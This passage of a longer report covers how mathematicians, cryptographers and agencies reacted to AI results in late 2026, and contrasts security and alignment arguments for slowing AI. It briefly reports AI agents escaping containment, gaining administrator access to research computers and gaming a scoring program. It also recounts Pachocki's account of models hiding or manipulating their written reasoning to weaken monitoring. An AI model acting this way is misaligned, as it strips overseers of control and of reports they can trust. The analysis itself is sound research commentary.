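No one seems to have published criticism specifically of this letter. Critics focused on another letter that 25 Fields medallists had published five days earlier, which was mainly about mathematics itself.

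### Aaronson changes his mind

Scott Aaronson, who had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, published *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* the day before the mathematicians wrote to Nurse. He began by recalling that twenty years ago, he and other sceptics found it wildly implausible that a superintelligent program would take over the world without warning. They said AI agents would first break out of containment and conspire to hack websites. Then AI would solve major mathematical problems, even Millennium Problems, and that would be the time to panic.

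Both things had now happened within two months. Aaronson argued that the sceptics had chosen this test themselves and could not honestly swap it for a harder one after AI had passed it. He called that habit a "shell game". In his view, people no longer had to believe in a long chain of speculation about the future, "only in the front-page news".

Aaronson was reconstructing the old prediction from memory, without naming anyone who had made it, but his account of what academic computer scientists thought in 2006 is believable. The prediction matches events closely, though not exactly. The sceptics had imagined agents with strange goals of their own, whereas OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying to satisfy a scoring program. The sceptics had also said only that warning signs would come before a takeover, which doesn't imply that a takeover will follow the warning signs. Aaronson's point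 was that it is still a mistake to ignore them.

In 2023 he had found Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for a shutdown consistent but had not accepted its premise. He now wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong. He did not expect anybody to need him to prove a theorem ever again. When he put his children to bed, he wondered what kind of future they could have.

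This is a large change in what he thinks is at stake but a smaller one in what he thinks will happen. He still saw "enormous uncertainty" about the future, and someone can call AI the greatest challenge of our lifetimes without expecting it to kill everyone. He urged readers to put aside their feelings about Amodei and Sam Altman and acknowledge what had already happened. He also thought the rest of our lives would depend on whether we could direct AI "toward human flourishing".

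Those are recommendations about what to believe and what to care about. They don't settle how long a pause should last or how anyone would know when to end it, two of the questions he had asked the signers in 2023. He had also said then that a single major tragedy might persuade him to support a pause. The events of July and September alarmed him, but neither was a tragedy of that kind.

### The advisory group

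Other mathematicians decided to advise the laboratories. On 21 September, nine of them introduced themselves on Terence Tao's blog in AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They included the physicist Edward Witten, the probabilist Martin Hairer, Gowers, and Ulrike Tillmann, who had endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group.

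OpenAI had first approached some of the members about an advisory board of its own. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent group to advise any AI company whose models were likely to affect mathematics. AGMAI's members are unpaid. The group promises to publish its recommendations, but it has no power over what a company decides.

OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result had by then solved more than 100 long-standing problems, and the group's urgent first task was to advise the company on how to release the solutions. The group does not advise OpenAI on the pace of its internal progress, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. OpenAI could therefore follow every recommendation without slowing the training of its next model.

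In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) answered suspicions that OpenAI controlled the group. He wrote that only the nine members took part in its conversations, and that they had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public apart from the obvious confidentiality rules. He also warned that it would be naive to think the laboratories wouldn't try to bend the group's statements to suit their public relations. The group's best protection is probably its freedom to publish, because everyone could then see if OpenAI ignored a recommendation.

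### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, on the group's recommendation, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results. The Next Web counted 722 papers, while *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) refers to 372 results, so some results presumably take up more than one paper. Aaronson picked out a dozen and thought any one of them could have been the result of the year in its area. The dozen included a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers and a proof that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

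Only some of the results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Even for the checked results, specialists had only begun to read the arguments, and Aaronson thought almost nobody had understood any of them yet.

His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, tried that evening. She is a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. If it is true, many optimisation problems are too hard to approximate more accurately than known methods already do. The release contained a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central part of the argument was supposed to achieve, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

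Moshkovitz had never doubted that the conjecture was true, so the certificate barely changed what she believed. She wanted to know why it was true, and for that she still had to work through what she called "some alien craziness". She thought there was a lot to learn from it.

The Fields medallists had complained in September that companies announced AI solutions "in a rush, leaving no time for a proper writeup", according to Mint. Releasing hundreds of papers in one day did not solve that problem. But withholding the results would also have done harm, because doctoral students might have spent years on questions OpenAI had already answered.

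Two weeks later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice", with experts in each subject guiding the work. It also recommends that universities give more credit for explaining results and building shared libraries. These proposals would help people like Moshkovitz whether or not AI development slows.

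### Concern for humanity and concern for the profession

The medallists' letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, used "misalignment" to mean that the companies' goals conflicted with those of mathematicians, which is not how alignment researchers use the word. Companies use famous problems to show how strong their models are, whereas mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding. The signers argued that if AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, the supply of new ideas could run out. The letter had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

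Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thought these objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians had changed their idea of what counts as understanding before, for instance when they accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb.

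The argument that the 42 fellows put to Nurse and the concern about AI's effect on mathematics do not depend on each other. The fellows' argument depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, so it would be unaffected if Nguyen is right and mathematics flourishes. Nguyen already assumes that the models are very capable. If governments somehow made AI harmless everywhere outside mathematics, students would still lose some of the problems they learn from. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalled trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him to understand polynomials years later.

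The two letters share some evidence. If people had contributed much more to the Navier–Stokes proof than OpenAI admitted, the letter to Nurse would lose part of its main premise. The medallists' letter would be weakened much less, and its complaint about credit would become stronger.

Fear for the profession might also have made some mathematicians more willing to believe in a wider catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* asked whether the medallists were "talking their own book out of fear". The same question applies to the 42, since a mathematician with no ties to an AI company can still lose standing or work because of one. That is a reason to check their argument about weapons with weapons experts, but not to reject it.

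Gowers's case shows that people's interests don't predict their views very well. AI had overtaken his research group, which was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it. OpenAI had given him early access to its models but had never paid him. He agreed with the medallists that mathematics was in crisis, but did not sign because he thought they treated understanding as the right goal for everyone. He wrote that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems.

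## November and December 2026: cryptographers and the threat to encryption

In November 2026 AI companies published a series of proofs about which problems computers can solve quickly. Encryption works only if some problems are slow to solve, so people began asking whether the models behind the proofs had broken any codes. By early December the US and British authorities wanted organisations to replace their encryption sooner. The cryptographers who spoke publicly mostly supported the replacement, and some also wanted AI companies to reveal more about the attacks they had tried.

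### The problems behind the codes

To make an RSA key, a computer chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone with a calculator can find that 3,233 is 61 × 53, but the product in a typical key has 617 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor one on an ordinary computer in any useful length of time. A person who could do so would be able to read messages encrypted with that key and forge its owner's signature.

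Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The user picks a secret whole number k, adds a public point P to itself until there are k copies, and publishes the result:

Q = kP

A computer can do this quickly even if k has almost 80 digits, because it can keep doubling instead of adding one P at a time. Finding k from P and Q is much harder. For the most common curves, the best known method takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps.

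Lattice codes hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. The user multiplies a list of secret numbers s by a public table A and adds small random errors e:

b = As + e

Because of the errors, an attacker has to find the lattice point closest to b, which is impractical in hundreds of dimensions. Without them, anyone could find s using school methods for simultaneous equations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted two lattice codes as its main post-quantum standards. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign documents and software. Both build the matrix A from blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns in which one row determines all the others, so describing a block takes 256 numbers instead of 65,536. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice. The structure makes the code faster but gives an attacker an extra pattern to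 exploit.

Even with this saving, lattice codes are bulky. Patton and Schwabe (2025) calculate in *Prepping for post-quantum* that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with the middle version of ML-KEM and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve. Organisations accept the extra data because a large enough quantum computer, which doesn't exist yet, could break both RSA and elliptic curves by a method mathematicians have known since the 1990s.

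### Why a faster method may break nothing

Mathematicians usually compare methods by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. An attacker cares only about problems of the size people use in practice, and the method that is better in theory can be worse at that size.

Take two made-up methods for a problem of size n. The old one needs 2ⁿ steps, and the new one needs

2^((log₂ n)³)

The new method needs far fewer steps than the old one when n is 65,536 (2⁴⁰⁹⁶ instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶), but more when n is 256 (2⁵¹² instead of 2²⁵⁶). If the code in use has n = 256, the new method doesn't make it less secure, because the old method is still faster and even that takes too many steps for an attacker to finish.

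Knodel applies the same reasoning to the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP, which is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. If they can, every hardness assumption of this kind is false in theory, but the effect on real codes would still depend on how efficient the methods for solving these problems were.

A better attack can also rule out a cryptographic scheme before anyone depends on it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, that a researcher had developed with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company had told HAWK's designers in June. The designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process the day after publication. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026)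 points out that HAWK was neither a standard nor in use, and that the attack doesn't transfer to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

Anthropic also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that encrypts most stored data. Coin Insider reports that Claude took about a week to develop the attack, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. If that ratio is typical, faster models will produce claimed attacks more quickly than people can check them.

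### From the November proofs to the rumours

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, as Wheatley reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP does not equal VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. This result shows that a certain calculation on a table of numbers needs more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the table's size.

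Neither proof breaks a code. If anything, the second is mildly reassuring, because it confirms that one problem people thought was hard really is. But the two companies had also recently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long it must take to solve a standard logic problem. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the new proofs raised it to 96%. People learned much more from the proofs about the models' ability than about encryption, and they wondered what else the models had solved.

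On 24 November, Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had changed his mind about AI in September, wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers. Such a method would break RSA. He later added that these were only rumours, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026).

The next day he made a weaker claim with much more confidence. He said he was virtually certain, from several reliable sources, that AI laboratories were withholding results that would break some of today's cryptography. But he did not know which codes were affected or whether the danger was immediate, and he said the results were far from a fast method of factoring. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI-labs zitten op 'bom' onder versleuteling van banken* reports an interview in which he raised a happier possibility, that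 AI had proved no shortcut existed.

On 27 November he wrote that he had information that the laboratories would soon publish an important theoretical result in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, and that it would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. In the same post he distinguished this from the rumours of more dangerous findings, which he took seriously but about which he had nothing concrete. Anthropic published a result fitting that description on 30 November, so at least some of his sources were well informed, but that doesn't make the factoring rumour any more likely.

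Some published work on factoring added to the confusion, because someone who heard only of a breakthrough could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. One paper from 23 November used AI to make a future quantum attack on RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Two days later Google published a new factoring algorithm that Aaronson considered important in theory but useless for breaking codes.

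On 29 November the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis shared a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and many people took it as a sign that a cryptographic system had been broken. He then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to announce anything. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT. They advise on disclosing a break, warning those it affects and preparing systems to survive it. Vaikuntanathan wrote that some of the claims circulating were exaggerated and others "flat out wrong".

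### Anthropic's lattice result

Anthropic showed its findings to several members of the group on 16 November. It published four papers on 30 November, and CIRG released its assessment the same day.

The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices, including some versions of the equations behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows like 2^((log n)^c) for some fixed c, the same general form as for the made-up new method. Cryptographers had believed that the difficulty of such problems grew much faster than that as n increased.

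CIRG wrote that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) gives CIRG's reasons. Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, the attack would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical.

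No one has a computer that could run the attack, either. The largest quantum machines have a few thousand unreliable quantum bits, but the attack would need billions of reliable ones, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026). A machine that powerful could easily break RSA.

The way the standards increase security also protects them. The attack gains its theoretical advantage as blocks get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep every block at size 256 and add more of them. The smallest version of ML-KEM arranges its blocks two by two, and the largest four by four. Strengthening a code by enlarging its blocks instead would add less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had expected.

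CIRG did not treat any of this as permanent and expects people to improve the attack soon. The important question is whether they can make it use fewer computing resources against the standards at their real sizes. CIRG also mentioned recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These are only slightly faster in theory, but they run on ordinary computers.

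The Block reported that Anthropic called its result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". The other three papers made the company more confident in unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern inside the blocks. CIRG member Chris Peikert also said the work made unstructured lattices look more secure, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

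Nobody can run the attack to test it, so its credibility depends on people checking the mathematics. Schneier recounts that in 2024 such checking quickly exposed a fatal flaw in another researcher's proposed attack. CIRG's members, who include some of the best-known lattice cryptographers, had two weeks with Anthropic's findings. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped to design both standards and so has a stake in their survival. But cryptographers also build their reputations by breaking codes, and none of the 21 would have gained much by defending a standard that colleagues could soon show to be weak.

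CIRG still recommended moving to the standards that Anthropic had just attacked. This makes sense because breaking RSA takes a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack does. A company that stayed with RSA because it had lost confidence in lattices would have weaker protection.

Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, suggested that blockchains skip lattice signatures and use signatures built from hash functions, which the attack doesn't affect. But hash functions can only replace the signatures. Two computers that have never communicated still need something like ML-KEM to agree on a secret key. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin wanted researchers to find alternatives to lattices for computing on encrypted data, "at least as a backup".

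### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones, urged the operators of national security systems to change their encryption immediately. The same day, it issued a second statement, calmer in tone, with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

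| | The NSA's own warning | The three agencies' joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems | Industry, other levels of government and the public |
| Assessment | Discoveries by AI companies pose "a significant threat" | Recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" |
| Action | Start the transition now, and isolate systems that can't change yet | Speed up the upgrade, with no dates or technical requirements |
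| Weakened codes | None named | None named |

The two assessments could both be true. A threat can be significant without being immediate, as it would be if the attack needed a better quantum computer. It can also be significant without being widespread if only a wealthy state could afford the attack, and such a state would use it against national security systems. It is also somewhat unclear what the NSA meant by the threat, since CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency was referring to possible advances in quantum computing as well as the AI discoveries. Still, a bank that read both statements would not have known which one applied to it.

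Late that evening the technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published their call to migrate as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, went further on X. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *'Do not ignore this'*. When someone asked what was vulnerable, he advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was.

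The joint statement confirmed that US companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting "some" cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). This supports Aaronson's claim that the laboratories had found something, but it doesn't establish that they had a new attack on RSA. The statement could refer to the lattice result that Anthropic had published two days earlier, since ML-KEM, which is lattice-based, already protected a large share of web traffic in 2025.

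The NSA's advice suggests that the threat is more to older cryptography, such as RSA and elliptic curves, than to lattices. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the agency requires national security systems to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are both lattice-based, at their highest settings. It probably wouldn't do so if it thought lattices were about to fail. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers. He also thought the NSA might be worried by the lattice paper, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

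Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, gave a more careful list of possibilities in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a new attack on the older codes that runs on ordinary computers, which would be fairly serious if it was efficient. Or someone might have found a better quantum attack or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors, either of which could let a smaller quantum computer break the older codes. He said nothing public made any of these more likely than the others. Any of them would justify moving to post-quantum codes, and he inferred from the statements that the people with full information still trusted the post-quantum codes.

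The agencies have not said what was discovered, which companies reported it or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Hours before Anthropic published its papers, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

### What the cryptographers asked for

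CIRG addressed most of its advice to people who use encryption, telling them to continue the transition, choose the highest security level their software can support, and design systems in which a code can be replaced quickly. It also encouraged hybrids, which protect a message with two codes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. It asked NIST to standardise a wider range of codes, even if some are slower.

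The group welcomed research on codebreaking by AI companies. It asked them to keep working with cryptographers and to responsibly disclose what they find. Peikert had made more specific requests in an article on 20 November. He wanted the companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to test codes properly, and to publish their failed attacks. People trust a code mainly because it has survived attacks, so reports of failed ones are useful. If a model had spent months attacking ML-KEM without success, ML-KEM's users would have reason to feel safer.

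Vaikuntanathan also wanted researchers to use advanced AI to try to break existing codes before real attackers did. He thought cryptographers had too often chosen efficiency over caution, and told them to have "Plan B and Plan C ready before Plan A breaks".

None of these cryptographers asked for AI development to slow. CIRG did not recommend a pause in training or a limit on releasing models, and the members who spoke to Fortune recommended continuing the migration and making systems easier to update. Postlethwaite did not ask for a slowdown either. The person who came closest was a central banker, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, who said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be careful about releasing new models. His request concerned releases rather than training.

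Their profession's habits help to explain this. Cryptographers publish their codes and invite everyone to attack them, because an enemy could find any weakness that they miss. To someone with that training, an AI that is good at attacking codes is a powerful new way to test them. Biologists would not spread pathogens to see which ones were dangerous, but an attack on a code on paper harms nobody if it fails, and may leave time to change the code if it succeeds.

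The argument is weaker if discoveries come too quickly. HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody depended on it, while replacing RSA takes years. The people who check attacks may also fall behind, as the month spent verifying the AES attack suggests. A cryptographer could therefore want both more testing with today's models and slower development of stronger ones. A pause in training would allow both, because existing models would remain available for the tests that Peikert and Vaikuntanathan want.

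### OpenAI's reported restriction

On 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. OpenAI has not confirmed the report or published Chen's message.

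The restriction, which covered lattices among other subjects, partly halted one line of work. OpenAI staff could no longer ask the models cryptographic questions or run their own open-ended research with them. But the company reportedly moved its work on breaking encryption to a "need to know" basis, so a smaller group could continue. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI slowed the training of its models.

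Chen compared the danger with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language behind about 70% of the web. Researchers had found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and some organisations took their websites offline while they installed the emergency patches of 21 October. Broken encryption would be worse because no patch could restore it. If a model found a fast way to factor RSA keys, everyone who learned of it would know a secret that could damage most of the internet, and OpenAI would have to protect it for years.

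A company can reasonably decide that it doesn't want such a secret until it knows how to handle it. But other people are looking for the same weakness. Anthropic was publishing lattice research on the day the restriction became public, and OpenAI has released models that outsiders can run on their own computers. Someone else could find the weakness and post it online. When biologists halted some DNA experiments in 1974, they did so openly and asked their colleagues everywhere to do the same. OpenAI's halt applies only to OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell whether it is still in force.

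Chen's caution also conflicts with what the cryptographers asked for. Peikert wants companies to publish a record of failed attacks, and attacks that nobody attempts add nothing to it. Caution protects people if the codes turn out to be weak, but it delays the evidence of their strength if they are strong.

### What a year's delay would be worth

Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher in quantum computing, proposed a simple test for how urgent the change is. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z the years until someone can break the old code. The data is at risk if

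x + y > z

How long a message must stay secret matters because a spy can copy the encrypted message now and read it once someone breaks the encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

Suppose a company sends contracts that must stay secret for 10 years. It needs four years to change its encryption, so it would finish around January 2031, Britain's target for the highest-priority systems. If the old encryption is broken in 12 years, a contract sent today will no longer need to be secret by then. But one sent just before the change must stay secret until year 14 (10 + 4), and a spy could read it from year 12. Every contract the company sends in the third and fourth years is at risk.

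If slower AI development delayed the break by a year, to year 13, contracts from the third year would be safe, but those from the fourth would still be at risk. Finishing the company's migration a year early instead would help just as much, also leaving one year of contracts at risk. With both changes, x + y and z would each be 13, and none of the contracts would be at risk.

The comparison changes for data that must stay secret longer. If a hospital's records must remain private for 20 years and someone breaks the encryption 12 years from now, the records it sent in the past eight years are already at risk. Faster migration can't protect them, because a spy may already have copied them. Delaying the break by a year would protect the oldest of those records and shorten the exposure of the rest. This is a good cryptographic argument for slowing AI, although the cryptographers who responded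 in November and December did not make it.

Slowing AI development buys time for migration only if progress in AI determines when the encryption is broken. If better quantum hardware developed without AI breaks it, a slowdown won't delay that. If a laboratory already has an efficient attack, pausing the training of new models won't remove it. The date when others can use the attack then depends on how long the laboratory can keep it secret and how soon someone else finds it. If the attack leaked or was rediscovered after one year and migration took four, even data that needed no lasting secrecy, such as an ordinary card payment, would be unsafe for three years.

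Migrations often take longer than four years. Britain's full timetable runs to 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. The US government wants its most important civilian systems to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures a year later. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said that the international target had been around 2032 and that organisations would probably have missed it anyway.

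Some of the work is quick. Patton and Schwabe reported that post-quantum encryption already covered more than 35% of the web traffic from human visitors that passed through Cloudflare in 2025, and the NSA said that many servers need only a change of settings. Devices with a built-in key are much harder to upgrade. A hospital pump, for example, may use such a key to check that its software updates are genuine. If nobody can replace the key, the pump will be vulnerable to forged updates from the time someone breaks the code until the hospital stops using the pump. The NSA therefore wants buyers to insist on post-quantum protection before they buy such equipment.

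A slowdown could also lengthen y if managers took it as permission to wait. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group estimated that the transition would cost the equivalent of 2.5% to 5% of one year's technology budget, spread over several years. Most organisations can afford that, but he called the transition "a silent upgrade", since nobody notices any benefit when it works.

### Calls for calm, and the argument about secrecy

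At the post-quantum event in Amsterdam on 3 December, Zygmunt Lozinski of IBM told the audience, "Don't panic. Build a plan. Execute the plan." He thought banks were doing well but "everybody else is asleep at the wheel", according to The Straits Times. IBM sells help with this work, but independent cryptographers were giving much the same advice.

Mallory Knodel was more reassuring, writing that "we are largely fine" because cryptographers plan for codes to fail and the system for handling new attacks had worked. Her confidence is well founded for the lattice result, which CIRG had examined in detail, but harder to justify for the undisclosed discoveries, because she had only the agencies' word that they posed no immediate and widespread threat.

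She also defended keeping quiet until a finding is ready to publish and blamed commentators for not waiting. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received an advance copy of the lattice research, blamed Anthropic. He asked why it had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" to develop and left people like him to announce that major cryptocurrencies were safe.

Knodel's defence is strongest for the technical details, because an attacker could use them and reviewers need time to find mistakes. The defence doesn't explain why Anthropic could not have said a few days earlier that its result threatened no system in use, which would have told an attacker almost nothing. Still, a company has good reason to be careful even about that, because if it denies every false rumour, people will notice the first time it refuses to comment and assume that the rumour is true.

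Peikert objected to a different kind of secrecy. He thought that uncertainty about what AI could do to widely used codes "does real damage", because people don't know which codes to trust and may abandon ones that aren't actually weak. Someone who hears only that AI has attacked lattices might put off replacing RSA, which would be a mistake given everything now publicly known.

The agencies have a better excuse for their silence than Anthropic does, since they may be protecting a finding that someone could use against systems still in service. But the details would affect organisations' priorities even if, as the agencies could argue, the advice to adopt post-quantum codes holds whichever of Postlethwaite's explanations is right. A hospital that knew an ordinary computer could soon break RSA might postpone other projects and replace it this year, while one that thought the attack needed a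 quantum computer could follow the normal timetable. The finding also may not stay secret. CBS News pointed out that a codebreaking method held by an AI company could be stolen, and in July OpenAI's own agents had gained administrator access to some of its research computers.

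## How the security argument for slowing differs from the alignment argument

The cryptographers who spoke publicly in late 2026 wanted faster repairs rather than a slowdown in AI development. Someone who shares their concerns can still argue for a slowdown, but that argument involves different attackers and different reasons for wanting time than the one alignment researchers make. An objection that defeats one argument may therefore not defeat the other.

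### The two arguments

AI agents threatened to tip the balance completely towards attackers unless defenders found new ways to use AI themselves, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. By the following August, AI was finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to Miller (2026), in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, who reported from Las Vegas that specialists expected a "rocky" few years. A security argument for slowing AI could run like this:

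1. AI helps attackers find and use software flaws, and each more capable model helps them more.
2. Defenders repair flaws more slowly than AI finds them.
3. Until defenders repair a flaw, anyone who finds it can use it.
4. Defenders are getting faster, so they could catch up if discovery stopped accelerating.
5. Slower AI development would keep discovery from accelerating as much.

Therefore, AI development should slow until defenders catch up.

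Many security specialists accept the first three premises but conclude only that defenders should hurry. To conclude that AI development should slow, they would also have to think that the time gained outweighed the drawbacks of slowing.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a version of the alignment argument in September 2026. The reasoning of Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, is roughly this:

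1. AI systems grow more capable as developers train them with more computing power, and they will increasingly do the research that produces their successors.
2. Developers have no satisfactory theory of how a system will behave in situations that its training did not cover.
3. They therefore depend on monitoring, and their main method of monitoring is becoming less reliable.
4. Some capable agents will pursue objectives of their own, and people could lose control of them.
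5. Research on alignment and monitoring may not keep ahead of the systems' growing intelligence.

Therefore, developers should slow down until they have shared safety standards that a system must meet before they go further.

The monitoring in the third premise relies on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise this text during training, so that the model has no incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reports that the method is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

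Pachocki wants slowdowns to become common, yet he says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Still, his admission that OpenAI's main monitoring method is getting worse is more credible because he had little commercial reason to make it.

### Point by point

| | Security argument | Alignment argument |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A criminal or a state using an AI model | The AI system itself |
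| Evidence | Counts of flaws and repairs, simulated attacks, real break-ins | Behaviour in tests, models' written reasoning, theories of how training carries over to new situations |
| What should slow | The release of models that are good at attacking, and the training of better ones | The training of more capable models and the automation of AI research, even if nothing is released |
| What the time is for | Repairing software and replacing equipment | Learning to align and monitor more capable systems |
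| When to resume | When repairs outpace discoveries and the most dangerous flaws are gone | When developers can show that the next system will stay under control |

Outsiders can check the evidence for the security argument more easily than the evidence for the alignment argument. Anyone with the software can repeat a test of whether a flaw lets an attacker in. The alignment argument is partly about systems that nobody has built yet. Good behaviour in today's tests gives only limited reassurance, because developers need a system to behave just as well when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

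Experts can study the same models and disagree widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. The article argues that some of the biggest problems remain unsolved.

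The arguments also differ in how much of AI development would need to slow. Someone persuaded by the alignment argument might be satisfied if AI systems did not take over AI research too quickly. Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. That distinction matters less to a hospital with unpatched software, because even ordinary progress could give attackers a better model next year.

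The time defenders need depends on what they are repairing. Anthropic says that a severe flaw Mythos Preview finds in open-source software takes two weeks to patch on average. Dustin Moody of NIST told The Korea Times that past changes of encryption have taken 10 to 15 years (*Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI*, 2026). A six-month slowdown could therefore help a lot with patching flaws but very little with replacing encryption. On the alignment side, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay quoted by The Indian Express (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*) that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

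Alignment writers have addressed when to resume in more detail than the 2023 letter did. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, rejects the idea of a single pause during which researchers solve the problem for good. Carlsmith wants a developer to submit a safety case before each potentially dangerous step, and a neutral body to decide whether it is good enough. This applies the safety engineer's rule to training as well as use.

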